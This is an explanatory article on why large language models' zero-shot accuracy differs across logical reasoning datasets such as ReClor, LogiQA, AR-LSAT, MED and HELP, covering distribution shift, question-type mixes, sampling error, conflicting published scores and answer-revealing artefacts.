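# Why zero-shot scores of large language models vary across logical reasoning datasets

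## Logical reasoning datasets and what a change of data distribution means

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers often test a model's reasoning on a logical reasoning dataset, a collection of questions whose answers follow from information in the questions themselves, so outside knowledge matters little. The usual measure is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model answers correctly.

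Accuracy can differ a great deal between datasets that seem to test the same skill. In *GLoRE*, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) gathered twelve logical reasoning datasets into one test suite. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 87% on one set of exam questions and 58% on another. They attributed such gaps to "sensitivity to data distribution" and suggested that models might rely on superficial features of the questions instead of the correct reasoning. Judging that suggestion requires knowing what the datasets contain and what it means for their distributions to differ.

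### Three formats of question

Multiple-choice exam questions consist of a short passage, a question and several options. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui et al., 2020) contains 8,678 such questions from China's civil service exam, which professional translators put into English. In one example, David supervises Jack, Jack supervises Mark, and David earns more than Jack. The correct conclusion is that one employee supervises another who earns less. It does not follow that Jack earns more than Mark, because the passage has no information about Mark's salary.

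*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 questions, about nine in ten of them from past papers of the GMAT and LSAT, the admission tests for business and law schools. The original questions had five options. To stay within fair-use law, Yu and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from each question, which also raised the expected score for random guessing from 20% to 25%.

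AR-LSAT also comes from the LSAT, but from a different part of the exam than ReClor's LSAT questions. According to *From LSAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), about half of each exam consists of "logical reasoning" questions and about a quarter of "analytical reasoning" questions. ReClor contains logical reasoning questions. A typical one states that drivers who choose to keep their headlights on at all times have fewer collisions, yet laws requiring everybody to do so do not reduce collisions. The test-taker has to find the fact that reconciles the two (only very careful drivers use headlights when they don't need to). *AR-LSAT* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) collects the analytical reasoning questions from nearly 90 exams between 1991 and 2016. These are puzzles about ordering, grouping or assigning things under constraints. In one, five students perform in a recital. Ginny plays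 before Fernando, Kevin plays before Hakim and Juanita, and Hakim plays right before or right after Fernando. The test-taker has to pick a possible order.

In natural language inference, the model gets a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (usually labelled "neutral"). Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Inference in Context*, built the dataset ConTRoL from 8,325 such pairs taken from practice tests for police recruits, medical school applicants and job candidates. In one premise, ten new television shows started in September: five sitcoms, three hour-long dramas and two news-magazine shows. By January seven remained, including all five sitcoms. The premise entails that at least one drama was cancelled, since three shows disappeared and only two of them can have been news magazines. The hypothesis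 that viewers prefer sitcoms to dramas is neutral.

Two other inference datasets, HELP and MED, focus on monotonicity, which is how replacing a phrase with a more general or more specific one affects what a sentence entails. "Some boys are happily dancing" entails "some boys are dancing", an upward inference from the specific to the general. "At most ten commissioners spend time at home" entails "at most ten female commissioners spend time at home", a downward inference from the general to the specific. In *HELP*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) generated about 36,000 pairs by computer for training, not testing. They therefore accepted some unnatural pairs, which made up 146 of the 500 they checked by hand. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) presents MED, a test set of 5,382 pairs. Crowdworkers wrote about three quarters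 of them, and the rest came from linguistics publications and older test sets.

True-or-false datasets state some facts and rules and ask whether a conclusion holds. In an example from RuleTaker, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, so the statement "Bob is green" is true. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) built RuleTaker by generating small random theories in formal logic and turning them into simple English with templates. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) revised and extended these data. For *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), students and researchers with training in logic wrote 487 short stories with 1,430 conclusions and translated each sentence into logical notation so that a program could check the answers. FOLIO has a vocabulary of 4,351 words, compared with 101 for RuleTaker.

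| Dataset | Origin of the questions | Possible answers | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | GMAT and LSAT, logical reasoning | 4 | 25% |
| LogiQA | Chinese civil service exam | 4 | 25% |
| AR-LSAT | LSAT, analytical reasoning | 5 | 20% |
| ConTRoL | recruitment and aptitude tests | 3 | 33% |
| HELP | computer-generated | 2 | 50% |
| MED | crowdworkers and linguistics literature | 2 | 50% |
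| RuleTaker | computer-generated | 2 | 50% |
| ProofWriter | computer-generated | 2 or 3, by version | 50% or 33% |
| FOLIO | expert writers | 3 | 33% |

The last column matters because equal percentages can reflect very different performance. A score of 60% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score on AR-LSAT, (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), but only a fifth of the way on RuleTaker, (60 − 50) / (100 − 50). Even published sources miscount the possible answers. The survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly lists FOLIO as a two-answer dataset, and the GLoRE suite lists three labels for HELP, which has no contradictions. Random guessing is also not always the right baseline, since a model that answered "true" to every question in FOLIO's test set would get 38.5%.

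### How the model receives the question

In a zero-shot test, the model gets the question and an instruction but no solved examples. A few-shot test adds solved examples to the prompt, with one, two or five in GLoRE and eight in the main FOLIO experiments. Neither method changes the model, whereas fine-tuning trains it further on examples of the task. Some older work uses "zero-shot" more loosely. Tafjord and colleagues, for example, apply the word to a model that they fine-tuned on computer-generated rules and then tested on rules that people had written.

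A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In 2022 and 2023, researchers usually had to prompt models to write one. Doing so raised GPT-4's few-shot accuracy on FOLIO from 64% to 69%. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), to write a long chain of thought without such prompting. Early examples are OpenAI's o1 mini, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. "Zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no solved examples, so a reasoning model can write pages of working before its zero-shot answer, while an older model may write only a single word.

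### Two ways in which distributions differ

The distribution of a body of data is how often each kind of question, wording and answer occurs in it. If *x* stands for a question and *y* for its correct answer, the probability of drawing the pair is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*).

P(*x*) is the frequency of question *x*, and P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is the correct answer to *x*. A difference in either factor is a distribution shift.

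When P(*x*) differs, the questions change but each question keeps its answer. Statisticians call this covariate shift. ReClor and AR-LSAT are a good example because both draw on the same exam. The most common tasks in ReClor are to identify a flaw in an argument (11.7% of the test questions), a necessary assumption (11.4%) or a fact that would weaken the argument (11.3%). AR-LSAT has none of these tasks, and more than half of its test questions ask what could or must be true or false under a set of constraints.

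When P(*y* | *x*) differs, the same question has a different correct answer. Suppose the facts say that Dave is green and rough, and no rule implies that he is blue. RuleTaker labels "Dave is blue" false because it follows the closed-world assumption, which treats anything unprovable as false. ProofWriter also has an open-world version, in which the answer is "unknown". A mistake in the answer key has the same effect as a change of convention. In ConTRoL's example about television shows, the key wrongly labels "no hour-long drama remained on the air" a contradiction. The two surviving shows that were not sitcoms could both have been news magazines, so the statement could be true.

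The rules of logic are the same in every dataset. If two datasets follow the same conventions and have correct answer keys, they can differ only in their questions, and a perfect reasoner would get 100% on both. Even a perfect reasoner would lose points if the conventions changed without notice. We therefore need to explain why a model's accuracy would depend on which valid questions it gets.

### When "out-of-distribution" is an inference

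Out-of-distribution data come from a different distribution than the training data, so we need to know both distributions to be sure the label applies. Clark and colleagues knew both because they generated their own questions for fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on questions that needed at most one step of inference, then tested it on longer chains. It got 99% of the one-step questions right, but only 37% of the two-step questions and 12% of the five-step questions, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. After training on chains of up to three steps, it got 98% of the five-step questions right.

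Outsiders cannot compare test data with the training data of a model such as GPT-4, because OpenAI has not disclosed the latter. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test whether language models cope with new data, calls a shift "assumed" when a study claims to test generalisation but does not consider how the test data relate to the training data. The share of such studies had grown over the preceding few years. The review suggests that the main reason is large training corpora, which are often closed to the public, and calls the trend a movement in the wrong direction.

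Results on FOLIO show why it is hard to infer from a gap in scores what a model saw in training. FOLIO's writers composed 304 of its stories from scratch and based the other 183 on templates that chain several syllogisms together. GPT-4 scored 75% on the stories written from scratch and 53% on the template stories. Schoelkopf and colleagues thought GPT-4 might have seen texts with logical patterns similar to those of the first group in training. But greater difficulty would also explain the gap, since most conclusions in the template stories depend on five to eight premises, and most in the others on one to five. Publication dates help only in part, because a question from an exam held after a model's training is new to the model but may be of a kind that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

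### A dataset's score as a weighted sum

Suppose that every question in a dataset belongs to exactly one type. The score is then the sum, over all types, of the type's share of the questions times the model's accuracy on that type:

score = Σ (share of the type) × (accuracy on the type).

Take a model that gets 90% of type X right and 30% of type Y. On a dataset with 80% X and 20% Y it scores

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

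On a dataset with 40% X and 60% Y it scores

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%.

A model's scores on two datasets can differ even though its ability is the same, because the datasets mix the same types of question in different shares. With two types, the gap between the scores is always the difference in shares times the difference in accuracies. Here the shares differ by 0.4 and the accuracies by 60 points, so the scores differ by 24 points. If the model were equally accurate on both types, the mix would not affect its score, so a gap caused by the mix shows that the model was already better at one type than the other.

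Yanaka and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, on MED after training it on a general inference corpus with hardly any downward inferences. It got 82.7% of the upward problems right, 22.8% of the downward ones and 52.7% of the small remainder that were neither, or 44.7% overall. It scored 40.9% on the crowdworkers' problems and 56.6% on those from the linguistics literature, even though Yanaka and colleagues considered the latter more challenging. Downward inferences make up 70% of the crowdworkers' problems but only 32% of those from the literature. Weighting BERT's overall accuracy on each type by the two mixes gives 40.7% and 56.9%, so the difference in mix is enough to produce the gap. BERT also did worse on upward inferences from the literature than on the crowdworkers' upward inferences, but better on downward ones.

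This calculation is possible because MED has one set of types for both parts. Across datasets there is usually no such common scheme. Yu and colleagues sort ReClor's questions into 17 types, and Zhong and colleagues sort AR-LSAT's puzzles into three. LogiQA has five kinds of reasoning that overlap, so that their shares add up to 123% and do not fit the formula at all. To find out how much of a gap between, say, ReClor and LogiQA comes from the mix, somebody would first have to relabel both. Even then, the formula would not explain why a model is good at one type and bad at another, or why its accuracy on a single type changes from one dataset to the next. The possible causes are:

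- cues in the questions or options that give away the answer without the reasoning;
- earlier exposure to the test questions, or to close copies, in training;
- differences in the wording or layout of problems with the same logic;
- faults of measurement, such as unsuitable prompts, answer formats that a scoring program misreads, and wrong answer keys;
- training data that cover some kinds of problem much better than others;
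- differences in how difficult the problems are.

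## How far zero-shot scores differ between similar datasets

Most of the GPT-4 scores in GLoRE, including the 87% and 58% mentioned earlier, first appeared in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023). The paper came out in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, and tested the model and its predecessor ChatGPT on five sets of exam questions and six natural language inference datasets.

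They used OpenAI's API, which lets a program submit thousands of questions and score the replies. They instructed the model to reply with the letter of the correct option or, for inference problems, with one of three labels. They also typed roughly 100 questions from each dataset into GPT-4's chat window and recorded the answers by hand. As a baseline, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on each dataset's training questions.

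LogiQA 2.0 is an enlarged edition of LogiQA, with test sets in English and Chinese. Liu and colleagues added 1,354 questions in the same format, taken from Chinese civil service exams from 2022 onwards, to test the models on new material. They assumed these questions and AR-LSAT were out-of-distribution for both models. For ReClor they used the 500 development questions, because its test answers are not public, and for HELP they used the training set. MNLI is a large general-purpose inference corpus. TaxiNLI consists of problems from MNLI that other researchers sorted by type of reasoning. ConjNLI tests what follows when one of several phrases joined by a word such as "and" is removed or changed.

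| Dataset | Questions | RoBERTa, fine-tuned (%) | ChatGPT (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 500 | 55.0 | 57.4 | 87.2 |
| LogiQA 2.0, English | 1,572 | 48.8 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| LogiQA 2.0, Chinese | 1,594 | 35.6 | 53.2 | 70.6 |
| Exam questions from 2022 onwards | 1,354 | 33.2 | 38.4 | 58.5 |
| AR-LSAT | 230 | 23.1 | 20.4 | 33.5 |
| MED | 5,382 | 46.8 | 55.0 | 89.4 |
| ConjNLI | 623 | 38.9 | 47.0 | 72.7 |
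| MNLI | 9,815 | 90.0 | 55.4 | 64.1 |
| TaxiNLI | 10,071 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 60.1 |
| ConTRoL | 805 | 48.8 | 58.5 | 56.4 |
| HELP | 35,891 | 39.5 | 42.1 | 46.0 |

GPT-4 scored 54 points higher on ReClor than on AR-LSAT, the widest gap between any two datasets of exam questions. The gap is even wider after adjusting for guessing, since GPT-4 got 83% of the way from a guessing score to a perfect score on ReClor and 17% on AR-LSAT. Both datasets draw on the LSAT, but their LSAT questions come from different sections of the exam.

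LogiQA 2.0 and the newer civil service questions are much more alike, with the same kind of exam, format and number of options. GPT-4 still scored 13.8 points lower on the newer questions. ChatGPT's score fell by 13.9 points and RoBERTa's by 15.5, while the human average in the study fell by only three. Whatever made the newer questions harder for GPT-4 therefore affected the two weaker models about as much. Language mattered far less, as GPT-4's scores on the English and Chinese versions of LogiQA 2.0 are within two points of each other.

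The RoBERTa baseline scored 90% on MNLI and 50% on TaxiNLI, even though every TaxiNLI problem comes from MNLI. A drop this large suggests that the training or scoring differed between the two runs, so comparisons with the baseline call for some caution. GPT-4, which needed no training on either dataset, scored 64% on MNLI and 60% on TaxiNLI.

### Two datasets about the same rule

GPT-4 scored 89.4% on MED and 46.0% on HELP. This gap is harder to attribute to different tasks, because both datasets test monotonicity, the effect of replacing a phrase with a more general or more specific one. The HELP score is below the 50% expected from random guessing between the dataset's two labels, though the prompt also offered a third label, "contradiction".

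Even if the datasets mix upward and downward inferences in different shares, as the two parts of MED do, that cannot produce a gap this large. According to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), the released version of MED contains 3,272 downward inferences, 1,818 upward ones and 292 that are neither. GPT-4 got about 569 of the 5,382 problems wrong. If all 569 were upward inferences, it got 1,249 of the 1,818 right, or 69%. If they were all downward inferences, its accuracy on those was 83%. These are the lowest possible accuracies for each type, so no mix of the two can give a score below 69%. GPT-4 scored 23 points below that minimum on HELP, which consists mainly of upward and downward inferences.

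GPT-4 must therefore have done worse on the same type of inference in HELP than in MED. One visible difference is the language, which may explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues quote a HELP problem with the ungrammatical premise "Tom said that neither parents had ever been to Boston". The hypothesis replaces "neither parents" with "neither one of his parents", and the correct label is entailment. The labels may also explain part of the gap.

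ChatGPT's scores on the two datasets differed by only 13 points because it did not do well on either. A model's scores can differ widely only if it does well on one dataset, so the unevenness became more visible as models improved.

### What chance can and cannot explain

Scores vary by chance because a test contains only some of the questions that its designers might have used. If *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions in each of two datasets, the standard error of the difference between the scores is

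√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ).

For GPT-4 on LogiQA 2.0 and the newer exam questions, this gives

√( 0.7225 × 0.2775/1,572 + 0.5849 × 0.4151/1,354 ) ≈ 0.0175,

or 1.75 points. The observed difference of 13.8 points is nearly eight times as large. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 17 points. Sampling noise can make the gap somewhat larger or smaller than it would be on a longer test, but it cannot create it.

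AR-LSAT has only 230 test questions, so GPT-4's score there has a standard error of 3.1 points and a confidence interval from 27% to 40%. The true uncertainty is larger because the formula assumes independent questions, while AR-LSAT asks several about each puzzle, and a model that misunderstands one puzzle may get them all wrong. The 54-point gap to ReClor is still far larger than this uncertainty, but smaller differences on AR-LSAT are unreliable. ChatGPT's 20.4% does not differ measurably from RoBERTa's 23.1% or from the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scores slightly lower than ChatGPT on the 805 questions of ConTRoL, but that difference is not measurable either.

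The tests in the chat window are less precise still. GPT-4 answered 73 of 97 questions from LogiQA 2.0 correctly and 54 of 112 of the newer ones, a difference of 27 points with a margin of error of about 13 either way. That agrees with the API results in direction but says little about size. On other datasets the two methods disagree by more than chance would normally allow:

- on MED, GPT-4 got 76% in the chat window and 89% through the API;
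- on TaxiNLI, it got 75% in the chat window and 60% through the API;
- on the Chinese version of LogiQA 2.0, it got 52% in the chat window and 71% through the API.

Either the questions typed in by hand were not typical of their datasets, or GPT-4 behaved differently in the two settings, or a person and a program scored its answers differently.

Two follow-up experiments in the chat window were also small. In the first, GPT-4 answered 20 of the newer exam questions in a single conversation and got nine right, compared with five when each question had its own conversation. On 20 ConTRoL problems, it got 13 right in a single conversation and seven in separate ones. The model got no feedback on its answers, so Liu and colleagues suggested that seeing more examples was enough to help. With only 20 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 15 percentage points. In the second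 experiment, they added "Let's think step by step" to the instruction for the 112 newer questions, and the number of correct answers rose from 54 to 61. This is a gain of six percentage points, with a standard error of nearly seven if the two runs count as separate samples.

### One solved example and two scores for AR-LSAT

The April scores may not be strictly zero-shot. Liu and colleagues put one solved example in each API request to ChatGPT to keep its replies in the right format. They ran GPT-4 through the same software, so its prompts probably contained an example too. GLoRE lists seven of these GPT-4 scores, identical to the second decimal, as zero-shot. In GLoRE's own comparison, one example raised GPT-4's average by only four points, so the example in the April prompts, if there was one, is unlikely to account for gaps of 14 points or more.

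AR-LSAT is the only exam dataset on which the two publications disagree. The first version of GLoRE gives GPT-4 73.1% and ChatGPT 51.5%, while the other publication gives them 33.5% and 20.4%. The hand count of correct answers also changed, from 19 out of 104 to 87 out of 104. The revised 2025 version of GLoRE still reports an average of 66.34% for GPT-4 over the twelve datasets. That average is consistent with the higher AR-LSAT score, since the lower score would reduce it to about 63%.

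The gap between ReClor and AR-LSAT is 54 points with the April score and 14 with GLoRE's. Different instructions may explain part of this 40-point difference. AR-LSAT questions have five options, but the April prompt described only A to D, while GLoRE's prompt also mentions E. If each letter is correct equally often, a model that never chose E would lose at most 20 of those points. The questions may also have changed, because no whole number of correct answers out of 230 comes to 73.12%.

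Later results make the lower score seem more plausible. *SymbolLKG* (2026), a paper on combining language models with logic solvers, reports 35% on AR-LSAT for a proprietary model with chain-of-thought prompting. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) reports 33% for Gemma3-27B, an open model Google released in 2025. It would be surprising if GPT-4 had reached 73% two years before Gemma without a long chain of thought. Still, a 40-point disagreement between publications that share authors makes this the least reliable of GPT-4's scores.

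### Reasoning models on the same datasets

The 2025 revision of GLoRE added three early reasoning models. The table shows two of them, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, next to GPT-4, and includes both of GPT-4's scores on AR-LSAT.

| Dataset | GPT-4 (%) | DeepSeek R1 (%) | QwQ-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 87.2 | 77.9 | 93.8 |
| LogiQA 2.0, English | 72.3 | 76.2 | 85.7 |
| Exam questions from 2022 onwards | 58.5 | 71.6 | 86.3 |
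| AR-LSAT | 33.5 or 73.1 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| HELP | 46.0 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| ProofWriter | 59.7 | 80.5 | 82.4 |

The gap between LogiQA 2.0 and the newer exam questions disappears for QwQ-32B, which scored 0.6 points higher on the newer questions, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Its scores on the four sets of exam questions in the table are within about eight points of each other, whereas GPT-4's spanned 54 points in the April study. AR-LSAT, GPT-4's worst exam dataset in that study, is one of QwQ-32B's best.

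DeepSeek R1's scores varied more. It still lost 4.6 points on the newer questions, nearly three standard errors, and it scored 12 points lower on ReClor than on AR-LSAT, the reverse of GPT-4's pattern. Its ReClor score is hard to reconcile with a later test that also used LSAT questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 633 logical reasoning questions from ten LSATs, with a two-sentence prompt and no solved examples. DeepSeek R1 got 97.8% right, 20 points more than on ReClor, even though these questions kept all five options and ReClor's have four. QwQ-32B got 92.9%, almost exactly its ReClor score. The two sets of questions differ, and ReClor also includes GMAT questions, but if ReClor were much harder, QwQ-32B should have scored lower on it too. DeepSeek R1's low score probably has more to do with how GLoRE ran the model or read its answers than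 with its reasoning.

HELP remained difficult for all three reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 mini scored 63.7%, slightly higher than the two in the table, although it trailed QwQ-32B by 16 points on LogiQA 2.0. Because the three models scored within about two points of each other on HELP despite differing so much in strength, their low scores are more likely due to a feature of the dataset than to a weakness of any one model. GLoRE does not include MED, so its results cannot show whether the reasoning models also score differently on the two monotonicity datasets.

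### Models from late 2025 and 2026

Several models score so close to 100% on LSAT logical reasoning that the test can measure little further improvement. In Ku's test, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 99.1%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 98.0%, and DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking each got 97.8%. Ku also gave the models 404 reading comprehension questions from the same exams, and each of these five models scored within 1.5 points of its logical reasoning score.

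Two much smaller models, which their developers had trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's chains of thought, scored far less evenly on the two kinds of question. The one based on Meta's Llama got 57.0% on logical reasoning and 72.8% on reading comprehension, a gap of more than five standard errors. The strong models' scores were near 100%, which leaves no room for a large gap. These models may be equally good at both kinds of question, or both kinds may be too easy to reveal a difference.

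Differences do appear on harder material. Thatikonda and colleagues tested open models on AR-LSAT and on Logical Deduction, a dataset of short ordering puzzles with constraints such as "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book". With chain-of-thought prompting, Gemma3-27B got 84% on Logical Deduction and 33% on AR-LSAT, about as wide a gap as GPT-4's between ReClor and AR-LSAT in April 2023. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has about a seventh as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), got 96% and 85%. Model size alone therefore doesn't explain a large gap on puzzles of this kind. Qwen3-4B's score on AR-LSAT also depended on the prompting method, falling to 37% and 18% with two others.

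*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, November 2026) reports scores for five current models on four datasets that all ask whether a conclusion follows from stated facts and rules. The models were tested on 182 to 225 questions from each dataset. PrOntoQA questions have two possible answers, and those in the other datasets have three. The ProverQA questions come from the hardest part of that dataset and need six to nine steps of inference. The scores below are for prompts that asked only for the answer.

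| Model | PrOntoQA (%) | ProofWriter (%) | FOLIO (%) | ProverQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100.0 | 89.8 | 84.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 100.0 | 96.4 | 79.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.0 | 53.3 | 67.0 | 49.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100.0 | 92.9 | 85.2 | 76.2 |

Most of these are small, cheap versions of their developers' models, so the table does not show the best that AI can do in late 2026. But it does show that models newer than those of 2023 can also have wide gaps between datasets. GPT-5 Nano scored 37 points lower on ProverQA than on ProofWriter, a difference of about ten standard errors. Every model did best on PrOntoQA and worst on ProverQA, as expected if problems with more steps are harder.

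The gap between scores on two datasets depends partly on the model tested. GPT-5 Nano scored 17 points higher on ProofWriter than on FOLIO, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 14 points higher on FOLIO, and neither difference is likely to be chance. Asking Gemini for a short chain of thought before the answer raised its ProofWriter score from 53% to 73%, but it still did slightly better on FOLIO. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with different reasoning models doing best on different types of exam question.

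## Cues that give away the answer without the reasoning

People who write test questions can accidentally leave hints to the answers. If right options tend to be longer than wrong ones, for example, a model can score above chance without understanding the passage. Such a hint is a dataset artefact, a pattern created by how the dataset was made that predicts the answer without the intended reasoning. A model that relies on artefacts will do well on a dataset with many of them and badly on one where they are missing or misleading, even if both datasets require the same logic.

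### ReClor's EASY and HARD questions

Yu and colleagues looked for artefacts in ReClor by fine-tuning five small language models (GPT, GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) on the answer options alone. They then tested the models on the 1,000 test questions, again showing only the options. The models averaged between 41.7% and 43.2% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

To find the affected questions, they trained each model four times with different random starting points. A question went into the EASY set if at least one model got it right in all four runs, and otherwise into the HARD set. A model that guessed at random in each run would get a given question right all four times with probability 0.25⁴, or 0.39%, which is about four questions in 1,000. Each model got 200 to 245 questions right all four times. The EASY set had 440 questions and the HARD set had 560.

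The EASY set probably includes some questions without any real cue, because four runs of one model on the same training data are not independent. If all four runs learned the same worthless preference, they would choose the same option every time and be right on a quarter of the questions. The accuracies allow a rough check. If cues settle a share *c* of the questions for a model and it guesses the rest, then

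*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.25 = 0.43,

which makes *c* about 0.24. By this estimate, cues settled roughly a quarter of the questions for any one model. The total for all five could be higher, since different models may have learned different cues.

Yu and colleagues also tried to identify the cues. For each token *t* (a word or part of a word) in the training questions' options, they calculated

p(right | *t*) = (occurrences of *t* in right options) / (all occurrences of *t* in options).

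A token unrelated to the answer should score about 25%, because one option in four is right. The highest score was 65.2% for "motive", which occurred 23 times, 15 of them in right options. "Thereby" scored 56.0% and "consequence" 52.4%. But each of the ten highest-scoring tokens occurred only 21 to 25 times in more than 18,000 options, so none could help with many questions. Some may also have scored high by luck. An unrelated token that occurs 25 times has about a 1 in 300 chance of scoring 52% or more, so about three in a thousand such tokens would score that high.

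Right options were also slightly longer, averaging 23.06 tokens compared with 21.82 for wrong ones. Neither pattern looks strong enough to raise accuracy from 25% to 43%. The models must have combined many weak cues or used cues that simple counts don't capture.

The next table shows model and human scores on the two sets. Yu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models and ten graduate students. Microsoft reported the scores of LReasoner, a later system that led ReClor's public leaderboard. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores come from *Abstract Meaning Representation-Based Logic-Driven Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning* (2023), which tested both models without fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 is the model behind the original ChatGPT.

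| Test-taker | EASY (%) | HARD (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, options only | 69.5 | 22.5 | 43.2 |
| GPT, complete questions | 73.0 | 23.8 | 45.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, complete questions | 75.5 | 40.0 | 55.6 |
| Graduate students | 57.1 | 67.2 | 63.0 |
| LReasoner | 87.1 | 67.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.3 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4 | 90.9 | 88.6 | 89.6 |

RoBERTa-large did nearly as well on the EASY set with only the answer options as it did with the passage and question too. On the HARD set, adding the passage and question raised its score from 22.5% to 40.0%. Scores on the HARD set can fall below the 25% expected from guessing, partly because Yu and colleagues filled it with questions that models given only the options had got wrong. A model that follows the same cues will tend to get them wrong too.

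Each student answered ten questions, and their percentages work out to 24 of 42 EASY questions and 39 of 58 HARD ones. The standard error of the difference is about ten points, so the students may have been equally good at both. But their results rule out that the HARD questions are harder for people by anything like RoBERTa-large's 35-point gap.

GPT-3.5 had almost the same overall score as RoBERTa-large, but its gap between the two sets was only 5.6 points. This is probably because RoBERTa-large was fine-tuned on 4,638 ReClor training questions and could learn from them what right options look like, while GPT-3.5 was not. GPT-4's gap of 2.3 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of 1.9. If ReClor consisted only of HARD questions, GPT-4's score would fall by about one point. In April 2023, GPT-4 scored 15 to 54 points higher on ReClor than on the other exam datasets, so the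 cues that the five small models used explain very little of that difference.

### A cue that helps on one dataset and misleads on another

A good score can hide a model's reliance on a cue if the test questions contain the same cue as the training data. Models trained on MNLI, a general-purpose corpus for natural language inference, tend to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. This assumption is often right, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor".

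McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI problems. But on HANS, a dataset designed to make superficial cues fail, their accuracy on problems that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

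All the copies had the same architecture and training data, so the size of the gap between their scores on MNLI and on these problems depended on chance events in training and could not be predicted from the MNLI scores.

### Large models that see only the options

A zero-shot model has not learned a dataset's particular cues through fine-tuning, but it may recognise cues that are common in multiple-choice questions. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested large language models with prompts that contained only the answer options, and found that models could score higher than they would by always choosing the most frequent answer.

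*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the test with twelve newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Every model scored well above guessing when given only the options, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, whose questions have four options. Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset when models saw the complete question, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone.

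Some of this success came from shallow cues. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, Gemini wrongly chose the glass bottle.

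More often, the models' written reasoning showed them recalling facts, ruling out false statements or working out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Inferring a missing question requires knowledge of the subject, so a high options-only score does not prove that a dataset is flawed. Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models remembered some questions from training, although no guess repeated the original wording exactly.

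An options-only score also does not show how a model answers when it has the question. When models wrote out their reasoning for complete questions, they usually mentioned shallow cues after solving the problem, as a check. On SuperGPQA, however, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored almost as well with the options alone as with the complete questions when they answered without written reasoning. Cues could therefore account for much of a weak model's score on a hard dataset. Written reasoning clearly widened the gap between the two scores for all three models.

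*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automatically distinguishes shallow cues from inferred questions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet see only the answer options, choose one and guess the missing question. A question counts as having a shortcut if the models choose the right option but the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. In one dataset, 21% of the questions had such a shortcut. GPT-5 judged whether the guessed and real questions matched, and it agreed with human annotators in 82% of cases, so the 21% figure is approximate.

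Fine-tuning is still an effective way to exploit cues. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the options alone, and the model then did well on new questions from popular datasets. DeBERTa, with only about 500 million parameters, was about as accurate on three of these datasets.

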